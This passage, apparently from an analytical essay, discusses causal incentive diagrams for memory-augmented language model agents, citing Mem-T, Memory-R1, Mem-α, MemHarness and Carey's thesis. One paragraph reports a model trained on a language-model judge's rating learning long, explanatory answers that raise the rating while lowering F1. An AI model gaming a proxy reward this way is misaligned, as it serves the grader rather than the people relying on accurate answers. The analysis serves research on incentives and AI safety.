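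Selection also occurs within training, where the formula being optimized may not show it. *Mem-T* (2026) deals with memory writes whose usefulness may become clear only hundreds of steps later. It traces successful answers back to the entries they used and credits the operations that created those entries. In part of the training, the model then imitates the highest-ranked operations. The formula for this part contains no reward and, read alone, looks like ordinary imitation, but the later answers still affect training because they determine which examples the model imitates.

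This method can also credit an operation for writing an entry that didn't help, because the entry can appear among the material for a successful answer without affecting it. Deleting a misleading entry can help as much as adding a good one, but it leaves no entry to trace.

### Optimal policies and trained models

Even an accurate diagram shows only what optimal policies would do for the scores it contains. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, Memory-R1 reached an F1 score of 45.02 when trained with GRPO and 41.05 with PPO, using the same Llama model and the same reward. A version trained to imitate GPT-5, without any reward, scored 42.81. F1 gives partial credit and the training reward does not, so these scores don't measure exactly how close each version came to the optimum, but they do show that the diagram alone doesn't determine how well a trained model will write and read memory. Everitt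 and colleagues likewise regard incentives as only one influence on behavior, along with limits on computation, the choice of learning algorithm and the system's interface with its environment.

Trained models also carry habits from earlier training. The models in Memory-R1 had already learned to follow instructions, and their prompts tell them when to add, update or delete an entry. GRPO in Memory-R1 includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. This penalty favors keeping some of the manager's existing habits even if they don't improve the answers, so a complete diagram would include it as a utility. Wang and colleagues removed the penalty from Mem-α to encourage exploration. The writer can then move further from its starting point, but it may still keep habits that training never tests.

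The same arrow can represent very different behavior. Yan and colleagues compared two rewards for the Answer Agent, exact match and a language model judge's rating, and the graph is A → R for both. Training on the judge's rating instead of exact match raised that rating from 57.54 to 63.58 but lowered F1 from 41.05 to 33.69, because the model learned to give long, explanatory answers when one word would have been enough.

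The strength of a response can vary just as much. *MemHarness* (2026) trains an agent to use a retrieved memory as it is, adapt it to the current situation or reject it. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the agent rejected 0.6 percent of memories when the recorded situation matched and 6.4 percent after a small factual edit. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the figures were 72.1 and 78.8 percent. The diagrams would show the same link from memory to action in both environments. The low rejection rate in ALFWorld is not necessarily a mistake, because some of the edited memories the agent kept may still have been useful.

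Carey's thesis discusses where causal models of incentives succeed and fail as models of AI safety, and it is clearest about what graphs can rule out. The work is theoretical, with worked examples but no experiments on AI systems, so it doesn't establish how closely trained models follow the incentives in their diagrams. Carey starts from the problem that developers often can't write down an objective that exactly captures success on an open-ended task. Analysts have a related problem, because even an accurate diagram of the training objective may not describe the goal the model learned.
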